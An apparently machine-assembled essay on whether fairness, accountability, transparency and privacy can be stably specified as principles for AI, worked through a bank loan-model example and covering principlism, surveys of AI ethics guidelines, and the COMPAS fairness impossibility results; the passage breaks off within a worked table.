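# Can Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Privacy Be Stably Specified as Principles for AI?

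## What it means to specify an ethical principle, and for a specification to be stable

Fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy are four requirements that governments, companies and professional bodies commonly set for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for systems that help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. A fair system gives no person or group an unjustified advantage or disadvantage. An accountable system has identifiable people who must answer for what it does and bear the consequences when it does wrong. A transparent system lets the people concerned find out what they need to know about it. A system respects privacy when its operators collect, use and reveal personal information only in ways that the person it describes could legitimately expect.

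Few people would reject any of these sentences. But each contains a word or two ("unjustified", "answer for", "need", "legitimately") that different people interpret differently, and a bank or a regulator has to choose an interpretation in order to act. In ethics, a principle is a general moral requirement like these that does not by itself settle what to do in a given case. Specifying a principle means making it more definite by stating who must do what, to whom, when, and how someone will check.

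### A model from medicine

Medical ethics faced this task earlier. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook built on four principles: respect for autonomy (supporting people's own decisions), nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (relieving or preventing harm, and providing benefits that justify their risks and costs) and justice (distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly). None of the four is absolute. When a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help, autonomy and beneficence conflict, and the principle that is overridden still carries moral weight. Philosophers call this approach principlism, and Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* describes it as arguably the most influential theory in bioethics.

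The people who drafted principles for AI followed this model closely. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reports that many of their statements converge on a set much like the medical four. For example, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Transparency and accountability are not on the medical list, so the two fields are alike as much in design as in content. Both combine a handful of principles, none of them absolute, with judgment. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, defends that combination, arguing that principles keep judgments principled "without removing agent discretion". Mittelstadt doubts that the design will work as well outside medicine, which has ethics committees and licensing boards to turn principles into practice.

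### From "be fair" to a number

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to screen applicants for personal loans. The model estimates each applicant's chance of default from income, debts and payment history, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above a cut-off. The directors tell their staff that the model must be fair.

That is a principle, and the staff cannot yet do anything with it. Their first step might be to write a standard: the model must not put applicants at an unreasonable disadvantage because of their sex or ethnic origin. It is now clear who could suffer the unfairness and on what grounds, but somebody still has to judge, each time, what is unreasonable. A rule removes most of that judgment:

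> Before release and every three months afterwards, the bank's risk team must measure the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refused, and compare it between men and women and between ethnic groups. If any two shares differ by more than five percentage points, the team must withdraw the model.

To apply the rule, the bank also needs a measurement, a procedure that turns records into the two shares. A creditworthy applicant is one who would have repaid, but the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its analysts have to estimate this, perhaps by lending to a small random sample of the people whom the model would refuse, or by buying other lenders' records. They also have to decide what counts as a default. Suppose they count a borrower as defaulting after 90 days without payment, and find that the model refused 96 of 800 creditworthy women (12%) and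 64 of 800 creditworthy men (8%). The gap is four points, so the bank keeps the model. If they count from 60 days instead, fewer people qualify as creditworthy, and the figures might become 90 of 750 women (still 12%) and 38 of 760 men (5%). The gap is now seven points, so the bank drops the model, although neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

Lawyers have long argued about how far to replace standards with more specific rules. On the usual view, rules are clear and certain, standards are flexible and sensitive to context, and each lacks the other's strengths. *Inducing Moral Deliberation* (Shiffrin, 2010) disputes this view, and its subtitle refers to "the occasional virtues of fog". Vagueness is useful in the bank example too, because the risk team has to think about whether a disadvantage is reasonable, whereas the rule only requires it to check a number. A team that only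 checks the number may stop noticing other kinds of unfairness.

### One concept, several conceptions

The analysts could have written a quite different rule and still believed they were spelling out "be fair". The standard explanation comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who took it from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) separates the concept of justice from the various conceptions of it. People who disagree deeply about justice can still agree on the concept, which is that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can agree because the concept leaves "arbitrary" and "proper" open, and a conception is one particular way of filling them in. As Mandle and Reidy (2015) explain in *Justice,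 concept of*, nobody can work out from the concept alone which distinctions are arbitrary.

So everyone at the bank can agree that the model must draw no arbitrary distinctions, yet disagree about whether using postcodes is arbitrary. One analyst thinks it isn't, because postcodes help to predict default, while another thinks it is, because in a segregated city they are a proxy for ethnic origin. Rawls acknowledged that his distinction "settles no important questions". He was also writing about the basic institutions of a society and warned that principles suited to them might not suit private associations, so the bank can use his distinction without adopting his theory of justice.

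Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, applied this distinction to constitutional interpretation. According to an essay in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter*, he held that judges should apply the best conception of the concepts and values that the framers wrote into a constitution, rather than the framers' own specific conceptions. If the bank's directors had adopted "be fair" decades ago with only prejudiced loan officers in mind, their instruction would, on Dworkin's approach, also cover the postcode problem. But someone would then have to argue about which conception of fairness is best.

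### Narrowing a norm by adding clauses

The philosopher Henry Richardson named the step from principle to definite requirement "specification" and gave the first careful analysis of it in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). He starts from the idea that the norms people hold have exceptions. *Specifying ends* (Richardson 1994) restates this as a point about logical form, that a norm need not cover every possible act in the way the major premise of a syllogism does. People can therefore refine a norm in light of a hard case instead of deducing an answer from the norm.

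As Furlan sets out the definition, one norm specifies another when it meets three conditions. First, if both norms are read as absolute, whatever satisfies the new one also satisfies the old one. Second, the new norm adds substantive clauses about what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom, and does not merely rearrange the logic of the old one or carve out an exception. Third, these clauses are relevant to the norm they qualify. Furlan's example narrows "respect autonomy" to a duty towards patients who have lost their competence, whose autonomy doctors must respect by following their advance directives.

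The first condition, which Richardson calls extensional narrowing, is harder to meet than it looks. Beauchamp and Childress offered "follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) recounts Richardson's criticism of it and gives a counterexample in which a patient changes her mind before she loses competence but never updates the document. A doctor who follows the directive satisfies the specification but violates respect for autonomy.

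The bank's rule has the same flaw. The bank could close a seven-point gap by refusing more creditworthy men, which would help no woman and which most people would doubt is fair. A further clause could forbid this, but the bank could still pass the test while charging women higher interest, and a clause about interest would leave something else out. Most numerical tests of fairness probably fail Richardson's first condition if it is read strictly, so they make better sense as parts of a specification than as complete specifications.

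Richardson meant his method to replace much of what people call weighing or balancing, which is deciding which of two conflicting norms matters more in a given case. The bank will face such a conflict when it compares refusals across ethnic groups, because it needs to know applicants' ethnic origin and privacy is a reason not to ask. If it balances, it might conclude that fairness matters more here and collect the data. Specifying would instead mean rewriting the privacy norm so that the bank may ask for ethnic origin only if applicants are free to decline, must store the answers apart from the loan files, and may let only its auditors see them. If the rewriting succeeds, the conflict disappears and the bank can use the new norm next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* says that after such reasoning the competing considerations "are not so much compared as transformed".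 It adds that calling one duty stronger than another often just restates the verdict.

*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* defends weighing and mainly objects that specification hides the weighing it relies on. In one of Richardson's own cases, the parents of a severely malformed newborn want to withhold nutrition and hydration. Richardson narrows the norm of respect for parents' choices to cover only reasonable choices that respect the child's rights. But this norm takes for granted an answer to the questions in dispute, which are whether the child has a right to treatment and whether that right outweighs the parents' authority. Furlan makes the related argument that a principle allows many specifications, and choosing among them seems to require the ranking of values that the method was supposed to avoid.

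Richardson claims only that specification can often resolve conflicts, so these objections do not defeat the method. They do affect how the bank should use it. Anyone who reads the rule a year later will find "five percentage points" but not why the figure was not three or ten. The bank needs to keep the reasons on file with the rule, or the next risk team can only obey it or ignore it. The team also cannot defend the figure by pointing out that everybody accepts fairness. Mittelstadt argues that the justification a principle gains from wide agreement does not carry over to the norms people derive from it, so each step needs its own.

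Furlan's deeper worry is that specifying a principle can never be finished. He defends the uncodifiability thesis, that no finite set of rules can capture how moral properties depend on non-moral facts. Sooner or later the bank will meet an applicant its drafters didn't foresee and its rule treats wrongly, perhaps a recent immigrant with years of reliable payments in another country and no record in this one. If the thesis is right, fairness can't be completely specified, but the bank may still be able to write a specification that is good enough for lending and includes a way to amend it.

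### Concepts that people never stop disputing

A harder doubt is that people may disagree about what fairness requires because fairness is a concept that people will always dispute. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that such concepts exist, and that disputes over them are genuine even though no argument can resolve them, because they are "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

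His illustration is an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles, with no points and no judges. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed and another on direction, and the title belongs to whoever plays best. Each team's supporters call their own side the true champions and try to win over the other teams' supporters. They are all talking about the same game, but they have no common method for settling who plays it best.

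Gallie draws five defining conditions from this case. The concept must be appraisive, meaning that applying it credits something with value. The achievement it credits must be internally complex, and people must be able to describe that achievement in rival ways by ranking its parts differently. The achievement must also be open, meaning that changing circumstances can modify it in ways nobody can prescribe in advance. Finally, each party must recognise that others contest its own use of the concept, and must use the concept both to attack rival uses and to defend its own. Gallie adds two conditions to separate a contested concept from a confused one, where people use one word for two things and need only notice this to clear up the confusion. All parties must acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, and it must be plausible that their competition sustains or develops what the exemplar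 achieved.

Mittelstadt explicitly calls fairness essentially contested, and fairness easily meets Gallie's first four conditions. Calling a loan model fair praises it for several things at once: accuracy, like treatment of like applicants, attention to past disadvantage, and a chance to correct mistakes. People rank these differently, and new kinds of data keep unsettling them. Gallie found two rival descriptions of social justice in popular use, and both fit lending well. In one, people get what they merit, so a fair bank lends according to the likelihood of repayment. In the other, people who cooperate share out the means to a decent life, so it also matters who ends up without credit.

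The fifth condition holds for regulators and campaigners, but hardly for an engineer who takes "fair" to mean a function in a software library. The last two conditions are doubtful. Fair lending has no single exemplar, though Gallie accepted a loose tradition of revolts and reforms as the exemplar for democracy, and the long struggle against discrimination might serve as one for fair lending. The last condition requires competition over the concept to be beneficial, but Gallie conceded that it can do too much harm. Some of that harm would fall on applicants who get different answers from different banks while the dispute continues.

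Even if fairness qualifies, it does not follow that every conception of it is equally good. People can dispute a word's use even when it has a best use, just as they can quarrel over a historical event even though something definite happened. Dworkin's judges look for the best conception, and according to *Introduction to Rawls on justice and Rawls on utilitarianism*, a theory of justice like Rawls's also "seeks a best conception". Gallie claims that no general principle exists for deciding which use is best, but his claim is about how people could settle the dispute, so there might still be a best use that they have no agreed way of identifying.

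He has a partial answer. A wavering supporter of one team might watch a rival play superbly and change sides. The performance may justify the switch for that person even if it only impresses everyone else, so there can be good reasons for adopting a use without any prospect of universal agreement. This means the disputes can be rational. It also seems to help the objector, because if good reasons don't depend on agreement, the lack of agreement is weak evidence that no use has the best reasons behind it. The fact that fairness is contested does not entitle the bank to choose whichever measure its current model happens to pass. The bank owes applicants and regulators an argument for its choice, and should expect that even a good argument will leave some of them unconvinced.

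### Four tests of stability

Philosophers use "stability" in more than one sense. Paulo's *Specifying Specification* (2016) treats Richardson's method as a way to make ethical theories stable, meaning that a theory's foundations are reliably connected to its application to cases. For Rawls, a scheme of cooperation is stable when people comply with it more or less regularly and there are forces that correct violations. Anyone who writes or judges requirements for AI needs to ask about four separate things.

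Agreement in wording, where people accept the same word or sentence, is the easiest kind to get. The bank, its regulator and a consumer group can all sign a statement that the loan model must be fair.

People who accept the same words agree in meaning when they take those words to require the same things. The three signatories may not agree in this sense. The bank's analysts think a model is fair if a risk score of 20% means a 20% chance of default, whichever group the applicant belongs to. The consumer group thinks it is fair if creditworthy people in every group are equally likely to be refused. The five-point rule is more likely to secure agreement in meaning because there are few ways to misread it, but a person can understand a rule exactly as intended and still think it is a bad one.

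A specification is consistent across cases if it gives usable and compatible answers in different uses and under different measurements. The five-point rule failed when the analysts moved from 90 days to 60. Writing "90 days" into the rule would fix that, but the rule would fail again if the bank extended it to credit cards, where a customer can make the minimum payment for years without clearly counting as either repaying or defaulting.

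A specification is durable if it survives new technology, new evidence and changes of government, or if people revise it by a known procedure. The bank might replace its model with one that reads every transaction in an applicant's current account. A new government might forbid lenders to record ethnic origin, and the risk team could then no longer make half of its comparisons. If Gallie is right that nobody can predict how an open concept will develop, revision will matter more than survival. The bank could name a committee in advance to review the rule each year and publish its reasons for any change.

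A specification can pass one of these tests and fail another. "The loan model must be fair" passes the test of wording and might go unchanged for a century, since no development in lending could show it to be out of date, but its signatories never agreed on what it requires. The five-point rule means the same to everyone who reads it, but analysts applying it to one model reached opposite verdicts when they changed their definition of a default.

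## Finding out what is agreed, and how much the agreement settles

A bank that wants ethical principles for its loan model could adopt one of the hundreds of sets that governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups have published. Since the late 2010s, researchers have read large numbers of these documents to find out what they have in common. Their counts are the main evidence that people already agree about the ethics of AI, so the strength of that claim depends on how the researchers counted.

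### Eighty-four documents, eleven principles

No database of AI guidelines existed, so Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) built their own collection. They kept 27 documents from four web pages that gathered links to guidelines. Google searches for six phrases, including "AI principles" and "ethical AI", added 28. Following up references added 17, and watching for new releases until 23 April 2019 added 12. A document qualified if an institution had issued it, its title or description referred to AI or something close to it, it took a moral position on what people should do, and it was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

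One researcher then attached a short label, called a code, to every relevant passage. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted them into eleven principles. The groups are broad. "Justice and fairness" includes equality, non-discrimination and diversity, as well as redress and the chance to challenge a decision. "Responsibility" includes accountability, liability and acting with integrity.

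Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six principles each appeared in fewer than half: beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

Jobin and colleagues describe this as a convergence on the top five, but they also found that the documents differed in four ways: how they interpret a principle, why they think it matters, which issues or people they apply it to, and how they would put it into practice. A bank that took its principles from this collection would face all four differences. Fairness could mean the absence of unwanted bias, respect for diversity, or a right to appeal against a refusal. Transparency could matter because it prevents harm or because it wins customers'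 trust, and a friendly leaflet might win trust without preventing harm. If the bank's model wrongly refused someone, some documents would hold the developers responsible, others the designers, and others the "industry". The documents even disagreed about whether to hold an AI system itself accountable. To make the model transparent, data protection offices and non-profit groups mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

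### Other counts and why they differ

Jessica Fjeld, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, had also noticed the surge in documents. In *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls hearing of a new set of principles every other day in early 2018. She recognised a recurring vocabulary but wondered, "how similar was it really?"

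*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compares 36 prominent documents under eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appears in all 36. Privacy and accountability each appear in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, safety and security in 81%, and professional responsibility in 78%. Human control of technology and the promotion of human values each appear in 69%.

A further count comes from Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, who coded 40 English-language documents from 2016 to 2019. The three sets of figures look like this for the four principles:

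| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Rudschies and colleagues (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 83% |
| Accountability | 71% | 97% | 75% |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 95% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 88% |

The figures for privacy vary most, from 56% to 97%, and the choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. The collection of 84 includes a report on malicious uses of AI and a German commission's report on self-driving cars. There is less reason to cover every principle in a document written for a narrow purpose than in the prominent general statements that Fjeld's team selected.

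The researchers also sorted the same material differently. Jobin and colleagues, who reviewed 84 documents, counted a rejected applicant's right to appeal towards fairness, while Fjeld's team counted it towards accountability. Jobin and colleagues also grouped accountability with responsibility, whereas Fjeld's team separated accountability from professional responsibility. The 71% and the 97% in the table therefore don't measure the same thing.

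Other reviewers arrived at different lists. Rudschies and colleagues compared four reviews and found that justice or fairness was the only principle that all of them treated as core. The list also changes with the field. *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling*, a 2026 review of professional codes, regulations and scholarship, finds convergence on privacy, fairness, autonomy and accountability. Transparency is not on that list, but the review treats it as part of the concern for autonomy, warning that opacity undermines the agency of people who seek counselling.

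### What a count of words leaves out

In all of these surveys, a document that mentions privacy once counts as much as one that devotes a chapter to it. The documents are also not independent of each other, since the 84 include three reports by one research institute, AI Now, and two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of guidelines from the engineering association IEEE.

Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. People often asked Fjeld's team why sustainability did not feature more prominently, and the team replied that it had not found enough related material to make a theme. That is a fair answer for a survey of documents, but a bank can't use it to decide whether to care about the electricity its model uses. Rudschies and colleagues argue that ranking principles by frequency favours whatever the dominant authors already accept and drops whatever is still in dispute. They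 suggest that solidarity may be rare partly because it is hard to say what it would require of an AI system. But fairness is also hard to specify and it appears often, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Fairness has a long history in law, and computer scientists have already turned it into formulas.

The largest gap is between sharing a principle and meaning the same thing by it. An example comes from the files of standing instructions that programmers write for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) analyses 40,079 of these files from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and finds statements related to ethics in 39% of them. The statements the researchers classed as accountability mostly told agents to stop and wait for human approval. Those they classed as fairness mainly concerned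 accessibility and adapting software to different languages and regions. None of the 702 samples they examined closely dealt with discrimination.

These files are working notes, so they shouldn't be expected to contain a theory of justice. But a bank's programmers could follow instructions like these faithfully and report that they had addressed fairness without comparing refusal rates for men and women.

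### Whose agreement it is

Of the 84 documents, 20 came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies, and no document came from China. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have favoured English. Fjeld's smaller set included Chinese documents, and all four principles appeared in a larger share of its documents, so the predominance of Western documents in the larger set probably did not produce the agreement in wording. It could still hide differences in what people mean by the principles or how much they care about them.

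The principles a document includes also vary with the type of author. Rudschies and colleagues divided their 40 documents into 14 from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from private actors. Ten of the public documents and nine of the expert ones mentioned freedom, but none of the private ones did. Explainability appeared in 13 public, 12 expert and 6 private documents, and accountability in 11, 12 and 7. With groups this small, the gap on accountability could be due to chance, but the gap on freedom is unlikely to be. The figures for contestability, the possibility of challenging a decision, may be the most relevant to lending. Seven public documents and eight expert ones included it, but only one private document did. A bank that consulted only other companies' guidelines would find plenty about privacy but very little about letting applicants challenge a refusal.

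None of these counts measures what the people affected by AI want. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested this with a discrete choice experiment, a method from economics and marketing that infers what people value from what they choose. In the experiment, 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia each made 11 choices between two imaginary AI systems. Each system was described by four of the eleven principles from the 2019 review, drawn at random and put into plain words (for fairness, "designed to be fair in operation"). The design was split equally among medical treatment, education and the assessment of bank loan applications.

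Across all participants, privacy counted most, followed by fairness and transparency, with sustainability and solidarity last. In the loan setting, fairness came first. Among Chinese participants, privacy had about a third of its overall weight and ranked below fairness and transparency. If these participants had just chosen more randomly, all the weights would have shrunk together, so the change in order suggests a real difference in priorities, at least between these two online panels.

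The preferences were weak, however. Carroll and colleagues estimate that if two systems differed only in that one offered privacy, the most popular principle, and the other offered solidarity, the least popular, about 56 people in 100 would choose the one with privacy. When the researchers grouped participants by their pattern of choices, the largest group, 47% of the sample, showed almost no preference except a slight one for responsibility. The researchers call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to oversee AI. That may be true, but people who found the choices tedious might have produced much the same data. Participants also chose between short phrases, so even a strong preference for "fair" would not show which conception of fairness they had in mind.

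The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, October 2026) identifies fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy as the four principles that "have survived into legislation". It locates each one in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act, Indian law, and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which are a recommendation to governments rather than a statute.

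This mapping of a few influential texts is Darapaneni and colleagues' own, and it is loose in places. India's data protection act does not mention fairness, so they turn to the equality clauses of the Indian constitution. They file the OECD's principle on robustness, security and safety under privacy. They also leave out the prevention of harm, which is debatable given how much of the AI Act deals with risks to health and safety. Their more important finding is that none of the texts specifies a criterion for fairness. The AI Act requires an examination of the data behind high-risk systems for possible biases, but does not define what an unbiased result would be. They call the convergence "a political achievement rather than a philosophical discovery", which seems right. Seven years after the count of 84 documents, the terms have been written into law, but much of the disagreement about them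 remains.

### Medicine's principles without medicine's institutions

Mittelstadt warned in 2019 against celebrating the consensus too early. He doubted the wisdom of borrowing the design of medical ethics because AI development lacks four things that help principles work in medicine.

Doctors and patients share the aim of making the patient better, and doctors have fiduciary duties, meaning duties to put the patient's interests first. Private AI developers owe duties of this kind to their shareholders, not to the people their systems affect. For example, a bank may profit from refusing a loan even when the refusal leaves the applicant without a car.

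Medicine also has a long professional history, including failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, focused on professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. Respect for patients' autonomy developed later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors, and the Belmont Report of 1978 responded to abuses in American research such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable account of what a good developer does.

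Medicine and software design also differ in how they get from a principle to a decision. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and institutional policies, so clinicians rarely need to reason from the principles directly. Software designers have methods for bringing values into their work, but these have been used and studied mostly in universities. They bring the right people and questions into the design process but are much worse at establishing whether the finished system respects the value.

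Finally, medicine has sanctions. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue, whereas a software engineer expelled by a professional association can usually keep working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis in which merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

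He concludes that the agreement hides deep political and moral disagreement, which will emerge when people try to apply the principles. Until then, the principles "remain vacuous until tested". Rather than abandoning them, he recommends binding accountability structures, case studies of real systems inside companies, and licences for developers of high-risk AI. He also wants more scrutiny of businesses as well as individual engineers, and warns against treating moral questions as design flaws with a technical fix.

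The comparison fits some parts of the AI industry better than others. A bank needs a licence, answers to a regulator, and in many countries must obey laws against discriminatory lending, so it faces sanctions that software developers in general do not. The company that sold the bank its model may not face the same sanctions, although the AI Act now places duties on both the providers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. But the law has not given the bank and the loan applicant a common aim. They will still want "fair" to mean different things, and each will have a reason to press for the specification that suits them.

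### Ethics washing

Because of this difference of interests, critics accuse companies of ethics washing, or publishing principles to look trustworthy and keep regulators away without changing what they do. Mittelstadt finds the charge hard to dismiss. A company can sign a vague code without giving anything up, and doing so immediately improves its reputation and gives politicians a reason not to legislate.

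Rudschies and colleagues found that private actors tended to name principles for which a law or a technical fix already existed, and that no principle appeared more often in private actors' documents than in everyone else's. This is some circumstantial evidence that companies were avoiding new commitments, but one would expect the same pattern equally if they were promising only what they knew how to deliver, and a count of principles can't distinguish the two motives.

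The prediction about legislation has been less accurate, at least in Europe, where the AI Act followed the wave of voluntary codes. The codes may have delayed or weakened the Act, but it is hard to know what would have happened without them. The charge is easier to test for a single bank. An outsider can ask whether the bank has ever withdrawn or changed a model because of its principles, and whether anyone there has the authority to do so.

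### Checklists and professional culture

In *A Critique of Principlism* (1990), K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert raised an older objection that would apply even to a company with perfect motives. They argued that the four principles of medical ethics serve at best as "checklists naming issues worth remembering". At worst, they wrote, the principles confuse people, because they look like guidance but give none, and because they draw on several moral theories without fitting them together. The principle of justice, for example, gives a doctor a topic to think about but doesn't identify anything to avoid, as a rule such as "do not deceive" does.

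Annoni (2026) thinks this dispute has lasted because the two sides want different things from moral theory. Clouser, Gert and their collaborator Charles Culver wanted to derive norms for practice from a systematic theory, while Beauchamp and Childress worked from practice towards philosophy. If Annoni is right that the two approaches are incommensurable, meaning there is no common standard for judging between them, neither side can expect to refute the other. The practical half of the objection still holds. A bank's risk team could spend five minutes each on fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy, then tick them off, and no one could tell from the four words that it had done the job badly.

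Checklists do have some value. A team with "privacy" on its list is less likely to forget it, and has a heading under which to start writing rules. Defenders of principles in AI governance accept that principles serve as a starting point in this way, and that turning them into definite rules is slow and contentious. But they say principles can also shape the culture of a profession, which the critics overlook.

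One argument for principles is that they fill the gaps between rules and make people more willing to follow them, so a good system of governance needs both. Medical teachers repeat "do no harm" because it affects what doctors notice and what they would be ashamed to do, even though it is too obvious to inform students and too broad to settle a question such as assisted suicide. Respect for autonomy began as a challenge to the older attitude that the doctor knows best. Two doctors may now work under the same rule requiring informed consent, but the one who has absorbed the principle behind it makes sure that the patient understands the options, while the one who thinks the rule a nuisance just collects a signature.

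This is a good reply to the claim that vague principles are useless, and it fits the evidence that codes change behaviour when organisations embed them in their culture and enforce them. It is a weaker reply to Mittelstadt, who complained partly that AI developers have no common professional culture for principles to shape. Medical students spend years among people who hold the same ideals and can exclude those who flout them, whereas a data scientist may move from advertising to lending in a week. Principles might help to create a shared culture, but that would take time and would probably need the enforcement he asks for.

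The reply also doesn't settle what the principles mean. Its defenders say that, for shaping attitudes, definitions matter little as long as people keep discussing the principles. That may be true, but two banks could sincerely care about fairness and discuss it often, yet understand it differently and so treat the same applicant differently. A risk team that cares about fairness is more likely to notice the recent immigrant whom its rule treats badly, but it still has to choose between the bank analysts' conception of a fair model and the consumer group's.

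## Specifying fairness: choosing among criteria that cannot all be met

The bank's analysts want scores to mean the same thing in every group, and the consumer group wants creditworthy people to have the same chance of a loan in every group. Even a careful team with good data usually cannot meet both of these reasonable-sounding demands. Researchers proved this in 2016 and 2017, during a public dispute over a scoring tool that some American judges consult.

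### Four criteria

The analysts are asking for calibration, which means, for example, that in every group about 20% of the people who receive a score of 20% default. When a model only sorts people into flagged and not flagged, the counterpart is predictive parity, which requires that the same share of flagged people default in each group. A model that meets one criterion usually meets the other, but Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off if the groups' scores are spread differently above it.

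The consumer group is asking for equal error rates. The share of repayers the model wrongly flags (the false positive rate) must be the same in every group, and so must the share of defaulters it misses (the false negative rate).

Under equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, the bank would refuse the same share of each group, whatever its members later do. Chouldechova thinks this suits hiring or university admissions but is hard to justify when predicting crime.

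The oldest idea is that like individuals should get like treatment, but it is hard to say what makes two people alike. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari call a decision rule unfair when people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes do not have the same statistical prospects. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether the justifying feature is what a person would actually do or the risk they present on the evidence. If a bank is justified in refusing a loan because the applicant would default, then all who would repay are alike and should face the same chance of refusal, which leads to equal error rates. If the justification is the applicant's risk on the evidence, then people with the same risk are alike, and the bank needs calibrated scores and a single cut-off.

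### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of rearrest. Its reporters used records from Broward County, Florida, and counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 44.9% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) had a higher-risk score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among defendants who were rearrested, 47.7% of white defendants had a lower-risk score, compared with 28.0% of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

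Northpointe and several outside researchers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found both sides' figures correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, but its error rates were unequal at every cut-off she tried. The two sides had applied different conceptions of fairness.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova's explanation needs only some counting. Take a group of N people and four quantities:

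- p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, such as default.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of repayers whom the model flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who default.

The model correctly flags N × p × TPR people and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the wrongly flagged stand to the correctly flagged as (1 − PPV) to PPV. Setting the two ratios equal, cancelling N and rearranging gives:

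FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova writes TPR as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The equation holds for any way of flagging people, so no algorithm can avoid this. In Broward County the rearrest rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity had to have a different false positive rate for each group, a different false negative rate, or both.

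Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores instead of flags. They ask for calibration within each group and for two kinds of balance: defaulters should have the same average score in both groups, and so should repayers. A method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

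If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, the share of its members who default. If defaulters also average x and repayers average y in both groups, then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, or p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction (x = 1 and y = 0), where every defaulter scores 100% and every repayer scores zero.

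Neither exception helps a lender much, since nobody predicts default perfectly. With equal base rates, a bank can always meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score can't help it choose borrowers. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the model with experienced loan officers would not avoid the problem.

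### What equal error rates would cost the bank

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups, A and B, apply to a bank for loans. In group A 200 would default, and in group B 100 would. The bank uses a model to flag likely defaulters and refuses everyone the model flags. In each group, the model flags half of the people who would default, and half of the people it flags would default.

| | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
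|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants who would default | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | Yes |
| Defaulters missed | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | Yes |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) | No |
| All applicants refused | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | No |

The gap in wrongful refusals is 6.9 percentage points. Under the bank's five-point rule, the risk team would have to withdraw the model, even though a flag means the same thing in both groups.

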